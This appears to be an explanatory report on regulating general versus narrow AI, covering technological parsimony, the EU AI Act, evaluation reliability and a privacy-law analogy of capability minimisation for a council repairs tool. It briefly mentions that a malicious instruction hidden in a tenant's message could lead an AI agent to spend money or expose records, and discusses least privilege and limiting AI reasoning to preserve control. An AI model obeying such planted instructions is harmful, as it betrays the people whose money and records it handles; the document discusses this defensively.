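Many frameworks call for careful review only when the stakes are high. Relins and Birks object that people often can't tell in advance whether they are. A summary of a minor incident may seem like routine paperwork until a supervisor reads it to decide whether a child is in danger.

### Technological parsimony and a pause

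Relins and Birks propose a rule they call technological parsimony. A public body should prefer a narrow tool if one could solve the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. Otherwise, it should record why it needs a general model. Relins and Birks expect that in many cases no narrow tool will be practical. The rule would mainly make organisations look for one before choosing a general product that needs no development. Privacy law has a related test of whether a measure is necessary.

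They also want police forces to pause operational use of general models until researchers have methods for testing the models on particular policing tasks, and enough results to show how they behave. An independent regulator would decide when the evidence was sufficient, and could suspend its approval if a supplier changed the model. Relins and Birks consider this standard achievable. They want the testing done before operational use because a force that has spent money, retrained staff and promised savings will find it hard to stop using the models.

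Relins and Birks also argue that each deployment has to generate its own evidence under operational conditions, which a force can't do if the pause stops it from deploying. The force could run the model in the background on live cases and hide the results from officers. That would measure the model's errors, but not how officers respond to them. A small, closely supervised trial would measure both, but the regulator would have to permit it as an exception.

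A pause on official projects also would not necessarily stop staff from using chatbots on their own. *Read and Ignore* (2026) cites a survey of UK public-service professionals in which 45% said generative AI was being used in their area of work, but only 32% reported clear guidance on it.

Relins and Birks argue that a wrapper doesn't turn a general model into a narrow one. If a company puts a general model behind a form that accepts only incident reports, they still class the product as general. They would also class a larger system as general if a general model performs just one step, such as extracting details from a statement for a conventional classifier to use. They want to stop buyers from assuming that a single-purpose product is backed by the evidence a purpose-built tool would have.

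This makes sense for bias and explanation, because the wrapper leaves the model's learned associations in place. It is less convincing for accuracy. If the wrapper restricts the model to answering "urgent" or "routine", the police force can run it on the same 1,000 old cases and fill in the same table. The result would be valid as long as those cases weren't in the model's training data. Confidential police files are likely to meet that condition, but published records are much less likely to.

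### Gebru's engineering argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks that building well-scoped tools is simply good engineering. She points out that nobody designs a vehicle to carry one person, a hundred people or some helicopters, by land and by sea. In *Frugal AI*, an interview published by the AI Now Institute, Gebru (2026) contrasts ChatGPT with speech recognition. A speech recogniser takes in speech and returns the same words as text, so its makers know how the output should relate to the input. ChatGPT accepts any input and can produce any output. Gebru says that this approach is "never going to be safe because you don't have a well-defined task".

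Her main example is Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes and translates speech, which some doctors use to write up notes on patients. Older speech recognisers misheard words, but Whisper sometimes invents whole passages. In one case, it turned a remark about a man wearing a necklace into an account of a man with a knife killing people. If the clinic doesn't keep the recording, nobody can check what the speaker said.

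The example supports part of her argument. Whisper is broader than older speech recognisers but still fairly narrow, and the European Commission's guidelines would exclude a model that only transcribes speech from the general-purpose category. An undefined task therefore can't fully explain why Whisper invents text. The way it generates text may matter more, and a narrow system can use the same method. But the example shows why a defined task helps people find mistakes. Anyone with the recording can compare it with the transcript and see that Whisper made something up.

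Gebru and Émile Torres made the testing argument more formally in a 2024 paper. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they argue that engineers can use standard principles to evaluate systems with specific applications, but can't properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for safety. They end by urging researchers to build "well-defined and well-scoped systems", according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

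Engineers do build some general tools, such as computers. A computer maker tests whether the processor carries out each instruction correctly, without testing every program that customers might run. Each program's author is responsible for the rest. Nobody has an equivalent specification for a language model that would let a buyer work out how well it will summarise a child's file. So Gebru's objection applies more strongly to language models than to general technology as a whole.

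Gebru works with small organisations that build language tools for their own communities, including Lesan for Ethiopian languages and Ghana NLP for Ghanaian ones. When Meta announced a single model that could translate 200 languages, some potential investors told such groups to close. She suggests that they federate, sharing data and offering customers a single interface. Customers would then get wide coverage from a collection of narrow tools, each built by people who know the language and its politics.

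### Regulating uses instead of models

Wang and colleagues agree with much of this analysis. They think general models lack the testing advantages of task-specific systems, and that a score on a broad capability test is weak evidence of how well a model will do a particular job. But they conclude that this breadth makes general models a poor target for regulation, and that regulators should base rules on what people use AI for and what happens as a result.

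Wang and colleagues start from the variety of uses for a general model. An employer might use it to rank job applicants, which risks discrimination. A parent might use it to write a bedtime story, which risks unsuitable content, and a lawyer might use it to draft a contract, which risks invented facts and leaked secrets. A single rule for the model could address only what all these uses share, such as the model's size or how much computation went into training it. They think such rules would be broad but shallow. A computing threshold could cover a harmless climate model and miss a small program that spreads misinformation.

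Companies can also redesign their products to escape technical definitions. Wang and colleagues compare AI regulation with the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer. Suppliers could respond similarly to a law that favoured narrow AI, by meeting its definition without making their products easier to test.

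They would still allow rules for a particular technology as a last resort, if rules about uses are impractical for the risk in question, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They think that catastrophic risks, such as bioweapons or loss of control, may justify such rules because it would be too late to act afterwards. Their position is therefore compatible with some of Aguirre's concerns, though they doubt that computing thresholds stay useful for long. They also cite facial recognition, which some US cities and states have banned for certain purposes. It is a narrow technology, so a technology doesn't have to be general to warrant its own rules.

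Wang and colleagues also argue that regulators should look at every step that leads to harm, not only at the AI. In their example, someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs an idea, a genetic sequence, materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill. AI might make the early steps easier while leaving the later ones hard. Regulators could then concentrate on screening orders for biological materials and licensing laboratories.

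Their approach makes it hard to assign responsibility, as they acknowledge. The developer of a general model knows most about how it works but can't foresee every use, while the organisation that adapts it for a particular use may understand little about the model. Under product liability law, a court normally has to decide whether a faulty component or the finished product caused an injury, but it may be unable to do so after a company has fine-tuned a general model. This also makes regulation by use harder to enforce, since the police force responsible for a bad summary may be unable to find out why the model wrote it.

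### The normal-technology position

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a theory of how technology changes society. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. Organisations and governments can therefore shape the results at many points after a model exists. In this account, what matters about the police summary is how the force checks it, who can challenge it and what happens when it is wrong.

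In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits on which models companies may release are burdensome and fragile. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so a limit would bring little delay unless governments kept tightening it. Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They prefer defences that work whatever tool an attacker uses, such as paying people to report security flaws and helping schools and hospitals to test their own systems. They admit that governments have done little of this so far. One reason is that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, while restricting a few companies looks simpler.

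In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to limit AI to protect them. Their examples include resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They would rather reform the institutions. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. That gap is consistent with Relins and Birks's claim that nobody has a settled way to judge open-ended work.

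Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments don't settle whether they should oppose a pause on police use of AI. They object to drastic intervention because it acts on anticipated harm, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. A pause would act on anticipated harm, but it would restrict the organisation that might do the harm, and a government could introduce it through ordinary legislation. It would also be a decision about deployment, which is where they want people to concentrate.

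Resilience depends on someone noticing the damage. A hospital hit by a cyberattack knows about it and can restore its systems, but a family may never learn that a missing sentence in a summary led a supervisor to close their case. Resilience to such mistakes would require regular audits and a real chance for people to see and challenge what a system wrote about them.

### How the EU's AI Act combines both approaches

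The EU's AI Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025). The rules for a system depend on its "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider has to meet strict requirements if that purpose is on a list of high-risk uses, which includes some in policing, recruitment and education.

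These requirements make the provider of a high-risk system treat it somewhat like a narrow one. Before testing, the provider must choose metrics and thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, and then check that the system performs consistently for that purpose. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to trained staff with the authority to intervene. Article 6(3) also exempts some systems from the high-risk category if they perform only "a narrow procedural task".

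The Act leaves much to the provider's judgement. It sets no minimum accuracy, and providers assess their own compliance for many high-risk uses. A public body that builds a classifier on a purchased general model and puts it into service under its own name may itself become the provider and take on the provider's duties, including testing. An organisation that changes a system's purpose may also become the provider under Article 25. For example, a police force in the EU that used an office chatbot to assess suspects couldn't rely on the supplier's claim that the product was for writing emails.

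The separate rules for general-purpose models apply however customers use the models. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Wang and colleagues would probably accept some of these additional duties as the last resort they describe.

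The EU is enforcing its rules for AI models before many of its rules for AI uses. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission's AI Office began enforcing model developers' duties on August 2. Lawmakers postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. So in late 2026, most of the testing requirements for a police or hospital system are not yet in force.

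### Whether testing one use can be enough

Both camps want evidence from particular uses. Wang and colleagues say that evaluations are most meaningful when they cover a model together with its application. Relins and Birks would end their proposed pause once such evidence existed. The two camps disagree about what to do in the meantime, and about whether testing a general model in one use can provide the kind of assurance that a narrow tool has.

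In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, to sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions. Yorke tried eight reasonable ways of setting up the task, varying the instructions, the examples and the form of the answer. Each one matched the human coders' labels on 68% to 70% of the questions.

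Although the scores were similar, about 24% of the questions received different labels under different setups. When Yorke ran one setup five times without changing anything, about 5% of questions changed label at least once. The repeat runs took place five months later, so changes to the model may account for some of the difference. The five most common topics were the same under every setup, but the top two swapped places in three of them, so the wording of the prompt could change which topic a minister would think Parliament cared about most.

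Yorke also showed how an organisation could make its results look better. Dropping every question on which the setups disagreed raised the main setup's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. UK guidance gives 80% acceptable outputs as an example of a pass mark, so a choice like this could affect whether a system passes. Yorke also applied a rule that sent an answer to a person for review if the model's score for it was below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% of answers under one setup and 41% under another. Part of that difference may come from the scoring method, which sometimes took the score from a point before the model gave its final answer.

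In this experiment, Yorke measured a general model's accuracy in the usual way, using a fixed list of topics and a set of human labels. This counts against the broad claim that nobody can measure it. But the result applies only to that setup, including the prompt and the model version, so a team that changes any part of it needs to test again. The problem is not unique to general AI. Yorke cites Marx and colleagues, who found that competing classifiers with similar accuracy can disagree about individual cases.

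Testing a system in its actual use matters because tests in other settings can be a poor guide to how it will perform. *Read and Ignore* tested AI agents in four simulated public services and measured, among other things, whether they read the relevant records before acting. Models' rankings on this measure correlated at only 0.19 with their rankings on a simpler test without the public-service setting, though that test involved just two files, so the figure is rough. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) compared existing tests of agents with a list of criteria for public-sector use and found that no test met every criterion.

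Testing can also cover a fairly wide use. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), the Open Data Institute put tens of thousands of questions about public services to leading models. The answers were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, and the models repeatedly failed to signal what they didn't know. An agency considering a chatbot for the public could learn a lot from such an audit. Westminster City Council in London has tried a way to keep such evidence up to date. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (2026) describes a database that links each of a system's interactions to the model and prompt behind it, and to any human or automated rating. Staff can then check whether automated and human ratings agree, and compare results before and after a change.

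When a task has a short list of possible answers, testing one use can be enough to support a decision about that use. The organisation has to test the setup it will run, keep users to the tested task and repeat the test after changes. This doesn't make the model narrow in Relins and Birks's sense, but a buyer can still find out how many urgent cases it will miss.

Free text is harder to test. Suppose experienced officers compare 300 of the model's summaries with the files and find no serious omissions. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (3 ÷ 300). In a force that produces 50,000 summaries a year, up to 500 could have serious omissions. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how often officers' own summaries leave out something important, so the force would need to test those as well. The 1% also covers only the kinds of mistake that the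 reviewers knew to look for.

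## Borrowing data minimisation and purpose limitation from privacy law

European privacy law bars organisations from collecting personal data just because it might be useful one day. An equivalent rule for AI would limit them to the capability, autonomy and access that a job needs. This could be called capability minimisation, after the privacy rule of data minimisation. Several people have proposed versions of it, usually under other names. The privacy rules are decades old, so their record gives some idea of how well such a rule would work for AI.

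### The two rules and the test of necessity

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, took effect in May 2018. Its purpose limitation rule, Article 5(1)(b), requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it later in a way that is incompatible with them. Its data minimisation rule, Article 5(1)(c), requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. According to the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*, an organisation must also tell people the purpose when it obtains their data. The UK's version of Article 5, reproduced in Eduverse's *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, now words purpose limitation slightly differently.

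A purpose has to be reasonably precise. Biega and Finck explain in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) that official guidance treats "improving user experience" as too vague. In a 2014 order against Google, the Dutch regulator argued that "the provision of the Google service" wasn't specific enough either. The data must also be relevant to the purpose. A shop that asks for a full date of birth to recommend products is usually collecting irrelevant data.

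Organisations may reuse data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Regulators consider how closely the purposes are related, what people would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is and what safeguards are in place. A company that collected an address for billing could not use it to recommend products by location. But the law makes exceptions for scientific research and statistics, and an organisation can also ask people to consent to the new use.

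Regulators decide whether processing is necessary by asking whether it would serve the purpose and whether a less intrusive method would do. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied both questions to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It told regulators to pay particular attention to how much personal data a developer uses. The alternative must also work, since the Board asks, in a passage quoted in IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, whether other methods would achieve the purpose "just as effectively".

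The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied the test strictly in January 2025. To personalise its messages, the French railway company SNCF Connect made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when they bought a ticket online. According to the court's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the judges found that a railway doesn't need this information to carry someone by train, and that a generic greeting would be workable and less intrusive.

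Necessity can also limit how many people's data an organisation uses. The French regulator refused to let a pharmaceutical company process the records of every active patient at the medical centres taking part in a prostate cancer project, since most of them didn't have prostate cancer. The example comes from *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton. CIPL's funders include Hunton and more than 85 member companies.

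Biega and Finck point out that the rules' requirement for "adequate" data can mean more data is needed, for example when a model makes more mistakes about a group of people because its training data contains too few of them.

### From unneeded data to unneeded capability

Storing data that serves no purpose creates risk without benefit for as long as the data is kept. Hackers can steal it, and a future manager can use it for something the people it describes would never have accepted.

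Unneeded capability may be a risk, just as unneeded personal data is. A landlord's repairs chatbot that can also write computer code is no better at handling repairs, but someone might trick it into writing malicious software. If it can look up any tenant's file, someone might trick it into revealing one. Spare abilities also tempt organisations to use a system for purposes it hasn't been tested for.

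Stolen data can do harm wherever it ends up, whereas an ability the system doesn't need is harmful only if someone can access it or the system uses it unprompted. An organisation can therefore reduce the risk by restricting access to an ability without removing it. The better those restrictions work, the less it gains from choosing a less capable model.

### A council's repair requests

Suppose a local council wants a tool to sort its tenants' housing repair requests. It first writes down the tool's purpose, which is to send each request to the right trade, such as plumbing or electrical work, and to pick out emergencies. "Improving services for tenants" would be too vague, because almost any system could serve it. The council also decides in advance that the tool must catch at least 95% of emergencies and send at least 90% of requests to the right trade.

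The council then tries several tools on 2,000 old requests, 100 of which were emergencies. (The figures in this example are invented.)

| Tool | Emergencies caught | Requests sent to the right trade | What else it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu on the council's website | 81 of 100 | 78% | Nothing |
| Classifier trained on past requests | 95 of 100 | 91% | Nothing beyond assigning its labels |
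| General model that may only return a label | 97 of 100 | 94% | Most text tasks, if someone removed the restriction |
| Agent that also books contractors | 97 of 100 | 94% | Spend money, send messages and read tenancy records |

The menu isn't accurate enough, so the council needs something more capable. The classifier meets both targets, so under a simple rule of capability minimisation the council would choose it over anything more capable.

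The privacy test might not, because the general model caught two more emergencies and the classifier may therefore not be "just as effective". A gap of two in 100 could easily be due to chance. If it were real, a council with 1,000 emergencies a year would miss about 20 more of them by choosing the classifier. Anyone who drafts a capability rule has to decide whether to accept any tool above a fixed threshold, which would allow those extra misses, or to require equal performance. For emergencies, equal performance seems the better standard, unless the more capable tool brings risks serious enough to justify missing those 20 emergencies.

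The agent is easier to reject because it sorts requests no better than the general model, and a malicious instruction hidden in a tenant's message could lead it to waste money or expose someone else's records.

The council also limits what its chosen tool can access. The tool needs the text of the request and perhaps a photograph, but not the tenant's name or rent history. It needs permission to fill in only one field of the repairs database. Some personal details may be necessary, though. A broken boiler is more urgent in a home with a newborn baby, so a tool with no information about the household could fail the people most at risk.

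Finally, the council sets a date, perhaps a year away, when permission to use the tool will lapse unless staff renew it. Before renewing it, staff repeat the test and check whether a simpler tool would now do and whether anyone has begun to use the tool for something else. By then a manager might want to use the records to identify tenants who complain a lot. That would be a new purpose, so the council would have to assess it from the beginning.

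### Limits on the model, its use and its access

The closest parallel to the GDPR is a proposal in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier. They imagine researchers at a public university hospital who train a model to detect depression and anxiety from voice recordings. Patients volunteer their anonymised recordings and medical records because they want to improve diagnosis. The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which runs it on calls from people applying for insurance. The model's score might be only one hidden step in a larger risk calculation, so nobody at the company would see a diagnosis.

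Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would prevent this with two rules, which they call purpose limitation for models and for training datasets:

- People may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected.
- Anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove why the data was originally collected, and must train and use the model for those purposes.

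The rule for datasets applies if the hospital shares the recordings instead of the model and the insurer trains its own model on them. The version of this rule on Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's project website is looser, requiring only that the new purpose be compatible with the old one. They would also require developers to register any model that lends itself to high-risk reuse, whatever its original purpose.

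The GDPR doesn't prevent the sale because it doesn't apply to anonymous data, and a trained model may contain nothing that identifies a patient. The insurer would have to follow the GDPR when it assessed an applicant, but applicants may have little choice about consenting if they want insurance. The hospital's promise to its patients doesn't protect the applicants either, because they are different people.

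The EDPB's opinion narrows this gap. The Board says that regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. If a model does contain personal data, an organisation that deploys it should check that the developer didn't break the law in training it. But the Board also confirms that the gap exists, because if a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of using it.

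The voice model is narrow by any definition, since it only estimates whether someone has a psychiatric condition. But limiting a system to one task doesn't limit it to one purpose, because a hospital and an insurer can use the same ability for opposite ends.

The proposed rules would be hard to apply to general models. A developer that copies web pages to train a general model could name training as its purpose, and the rules would then allow almost any use. If the rules instead went by people's purpose in writing the pages, they would prohibit most general models. Strict rules could also block reuse that patients would welcome, such as lending the voice model to a crisis helpline, unless the hospital had defined its purpose broadly enough to include it.

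UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, includes a broader principle of proportionality in its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Under this principle, an organisation should be able to justify both its decision to use AI and its choice of method, and should go no further than a legitimate aim requires. The principle also rules out social scoring and mass surveillance. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, and it doesn't specify how to compare the capabilities of different methods.

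In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege, the security rule of granting only the permissions a job needs. The rule matters more for an AI agent than for an ordinary program, because the agent chooses its own steps and text it reads can misdirect it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the software tools it may use and the actions it may take. They argue that traditional access control covers only the data.

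For the council, tools and actions are the easiest to control. Ordinary software can check each request the agent makes and refuse any that isn't on an approved list. Inferences are much harder to control. A message about damp in a child's bedroom might reveal that the child has asthma, and the council can't easily stop a language model from working this out. It can only stop the model from recording the conclusion or acting on it.

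Yudkowsky's minimality principle is the most unusual version because it limits how an AI system thinks. It applies to the first AI able to match people at most intellectual work. According to *Minimality principle*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, even a slightly more powerful system would be slightly more dangerous to build at that point. Developers should therefore use that first AI only for the least dangerous plan that would stop the next such systems from destroying the world. This means the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking, even if another plan involves fewer actions that look risky.

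The same idea applies to how a system reasons. An AI that searches every field of knowledge for ways to reach a goal might be dangerous, because it could find strategies that nobody had considered. A system that followed the principle would normally search only one field. It would need permission to search more widely, and its operators would check the results before it continued. This resembles least privilege, but it restricts kinds of thinking rather than access to files. Operators would have to recognise those kinds of thinking inside the system, which is far harder than checking whether it has opened a file.

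A more practical limit on the model is Relins and Birks's technological parsimony, the principle that public bodies should prefer a narrow tool if one would work.

| Proposal | What it mainly limits | What it would mean for the repairs tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation for models | Use, including sale to others | Nobody may use it to screen people applying for a tenancy |
| UNESCO's proportionality principle | The choice of method, and its use | The council must justify using AI instead of a menu |
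| Least privilege | Access | The tool can read a request and fill in one field |
| Minimality principle | The model's reasoning | The tool considers only repairs unless staff approve a wider search |
| Technological parsimony | The model | The council uses a classifier if one would work |

### Whether the privacy rules worked

The best evidence on how the GDPR changed companies' behaviour comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026). The paper uses a global cloud-computing provider's records of how much data tens of thousands of firms stored and how much computation they did from 2015 to 2021. It compares firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms in the same industries that operated only in the US. If the two groups would have changed in the same way without the GDPR, the gap that opened between them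 after 2018 shows the law's effect.

Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms were storing 26% less data than comparable US firms and doing 15% less processing. Demirer and colleagues calculated that a 22% average rise in the cost of data would have led firms to make these changes, ranging from 15% in manufacturing to 28% in software.

Firms' total production costs rose much less, by about 0.6% in software, 0.2% in other services and 0.1% in manufacturing. Data accounts for 23% of what firms spend on data and computation combined, and that spending is a small part of most firms' costs. The increase still came to about €18 billion a year across all EU firms in these industries.

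A privacy law can apparently lead firms to keep much less data at a modest cost to each, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy it. But the study measured the effect of the whole GDPR, including its security requirements and fines for data breaches, so purpose limitation and data minimisation may have contributed only part of the change. The records also show only how many gigabytes firms stored, not whether they deleted the data they didn't need or whether anyone was safer as a result.

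The cost estimates leave out multinational companies and any effect on innovation. Demirer and colleagues cite other studies that found the GDPR reduced investment in technology ventures, drove some apps off the market and made the advertising technology market more concentrated. In their own data, larger firms faced smaller cost increases. A rule on AI capability could have a similar effect if small suppliers found it harder than large ones to prove that their products were no more capable than necessary.

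The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive contained many of the same requirements as the GDPR, which replaced it, but few companies complied because the fines were so low, according to Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) in *The European Union general data protection regulation*. When the French regulator imposed its maximum fine on Facebook in 2017, the fine was €150,000. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on data minimisation in machine learning, reports that fines for breaking data minimisation rules have reached hundreds of millions of dollars under the newer laws. The penalties changed much more than the principles did, so they probably explain much of the difference in how seriously companies took the rules.

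In 2021, Biega and Finck judged enforcement insufficient even with larger fines, and noted that outsiders had almost no way of checking whether a company used data as its privacy policy said. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the GDPR's purpose limitation rule "rather toothless", partly because organisations decide for themselves whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one.

Companies can also get around the rule by wording their purposes carefully. Biega and Finck think that a video service could not give "improving user experience" as its purpose, but could probably give the purpose as providing personalised video recommendations. It could then collect much the same data. They conclude that having to specify a purpose does little by itself to limit what organisations do, though it makes them think about why they want the data. The ban on incompatible reuse is a stronger constraint,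 but a company can get around it by obtaining its users' consent.

Data minimisation can also conflict with fairness. A system that uses less data may lose little accuracy overall but become noticeably worse for particular groups. And a company that doesn't record its customers' ethnicity will find it harder to check whether its product discriminates by ethnicity.

Biega and Finck reject the argument that machine learning can't work with less data. In search, recommendation and several other fields, researchers have found that each additional batch of data improves a model by less than the one before. Sometimes a system can discard old records with little loss. Staab and colleagues add that selecting data carefully can often improve a model as well as save money. Much of this evidence comes from systems that do one kind of job, so it is a weaker guide to general models, which need material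 on almost every subject.

### Pressure to loosen the rules

CIPL argues that regulators should interpret data minimisation flexibly for AI. The law forbids using more data than necessary, but a developer may need a lot of data to make a model accurate or fair. CIPL suggests a five-step test in which an organisation defines its purpose and how it will measure success, considers less intrusive methods, shows that it needs the amount of data it has chosen, limits how long it keeps the data, and reviews its decisions. The council could use nearly the same steps to choose its repairs tool.

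CIPL's funders would benefit from a flexible interpretation, but part of its argument has independent support. The French regulator, for example, also says that data minimisation doesn't rule out large training datasets. CIPL is less convincing when it argues that developers may need to keep data because its value could emerge later. Any data might turn out to be useful, so this argument would let developers keep almost any data. The UK regulator's guidance, as CIPL itself summarises it, says that organisations shouldn't process extra data on the chance that it becomes useful.

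European lawmakers are considering changes to privacy law, which the European Commission proposed in late 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), the proposal would have treated information as personal data only if the organisation holding it could identify the person. It would also have given companies a clearer right to process personal data for AI on the basis of their "legitimate interests", without asking for consent. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the member states' draft had dropped both ideas by May 2026.

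On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed a negotiating position that restored help for AI developers. The Council of the EU presents the position as a simplification in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it keeps the existing definition of personal data but aims to "streamline AI training". Tomas Rudl describes the change in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) as releasing personal data for AI training. The campaign group noyb objected in *AI* (2026) that it would create "massive loopholes for AI".

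The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the agreement would maintain high privacy standards, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign website GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until they agree, the existing rules stay in force. A rule limiting AI capability would probably face similar pressure, since it would restrict the same industry more directly.

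### Where the comparison breaks down

The council can count the fields in its tenant database and delete one, but it has no comparable list of what a language model can do. Even for data, Staab and colleagues call the number of sensitive fields a naive measure of risk, because other fields may reveal the same information. A better measure is how often an attacker could reconstruct the missing data or work out who someone is. An evaluator could measure spare capability in a similar way, by how often a skilled attacker gets the repairs tool to do something other than sort repairs. Such a test can find abilities, but it can't rule out others.

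Deleting an ability is harder still, although researchers have developed methods to attempt it. Privacy regulators face the same difficulty once personal data has gone into a model. Biega and Finck note that completely removing one person's data often requires retraining the model from scratch. The comparison with privacy law is therefore least helpful for trained models, because privacy rules work badly there too.

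A general model also has no single purpose against which to judge necessity. CIPL proposes that regulators treat training such a model as a purpose in its own right, separate from its later uses. That may be a sensible way to handle training data, but it would not limit capability, because almost any ability is necessary for a model that is meant to do everything. The council does have a definite purpose, so capability minimisation makes much more sense as a rule for organisations that use AI than for companies that develop general models.

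Even when a tool has a definite purpose, it may be impossible to tell which abilities it doesn't need. Suppose a tenant writes that the bathroom light fizzes whenever the people upstairs have a bath. Water is probably leaking into the wiring, which makes this an emergency. A model with broad knowledge might identify the emergency, while a classifier might not if nobody had reported anything similar before. The general model might also handle requests in languages that rarely appear in the council's records. Nobody could have listed these abilities in advance as ones a repairs tool needs. The GDPR allows for this by requiring data to be adequate as well as limited, and a capability rule would need a similar provision.

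Minimisation also has narrower benefits when applied to capability than when applied to data. Nobody can steal data from the council that it never collected, but a general model still exists if the council declines to use it, and criminals can use it as easily as before. Declining to use the model protects the council and its tenants, but it doesn't prevent someone else from using AI to build a weapon, and it doesn't address the loss of control that worries Aguirre.

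Privacy law also relies partly on the people it protects to enforce it. A tenant can ask to see what data the council holds, have mistakes corrected and complain to a regulator. Tenants have no comparable right to object that the council's software is more capable than it needs to be, and most would have no way of knowing. Auditors and regulators would have to enforce limits on capability almost entirely by themselves, and they have struggled to enforce privacy rules even with the public's help. The council could make their job easier by publishing its purpose in using the software, its test results and its reasons for rejecting simpler tools.

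## The case for general systems: capability and demand

The council that wants to sort its repair requests has dozens of other jobs that software might help with, such as summarising objections to planning applications and checking benefit forms for missing answers. If it uses a narrow tool for each job, it must pay for data, engineers and testing every time. With a general model, starting the next job takes little more than a written instruction.

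This difference in cost is one reason to doubt that limits on scope will last. Sceptics also point out that general models now do many jobs better than specialised ones, that hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use them, and that companies and countries fear falling behind rivals that adopt them.

### What the next task costs

Suppose a classifier costs £60,000 to build and test, plus 0.1p for each request it sorts. A general model costs £10,000 to set up, nearly all of it for testing, plus 2p a request. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The classifier costs £50,000 more at the start but saves 1.9p a request, so it pays for itself after about 2.6 million requests. A bank with 10 million customer messages a year would reach that number in about three months, while a council with 40,000 repair requests a year would take about 66 years.

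The council's result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. Retesting the general model after every prompt or version change might cost £5,000 a year more than maintaining a classifier. The council could also build the classifier for perhaps £15,000 by having a general model label its old requests and staff check a sample.

| Council's situation | Time for the classifier to pay for itself |
|---|---|
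| Original figures | 66 years |
| General model needs an extra £5,000 of testing a year | 9 years |
| Classifier costs only £15,000 to build | 7 years |
| Both changes | 10 months |

The price of running the models hardly matters at this scale. The general model is cheaper because the council doesn't have to build a tool, but the saving shrinks if the council tests the model as carefully as it would test a classifier. An organisation that also skips the testing will spend very little on a general model.

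General models also have a cost advantage, which the table leaves out. A developer pays to train one once and recovers the cost from millions of customers, while a company that makes a classifier for housing repairs can sell it only to landlords. Many jobs are too small for anyone to build a narrow tool for them. A charity that writes two grant applications a year will never commission grant-writing software, so its choice is between a general model and no AI.

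### Contests between general and specialised models

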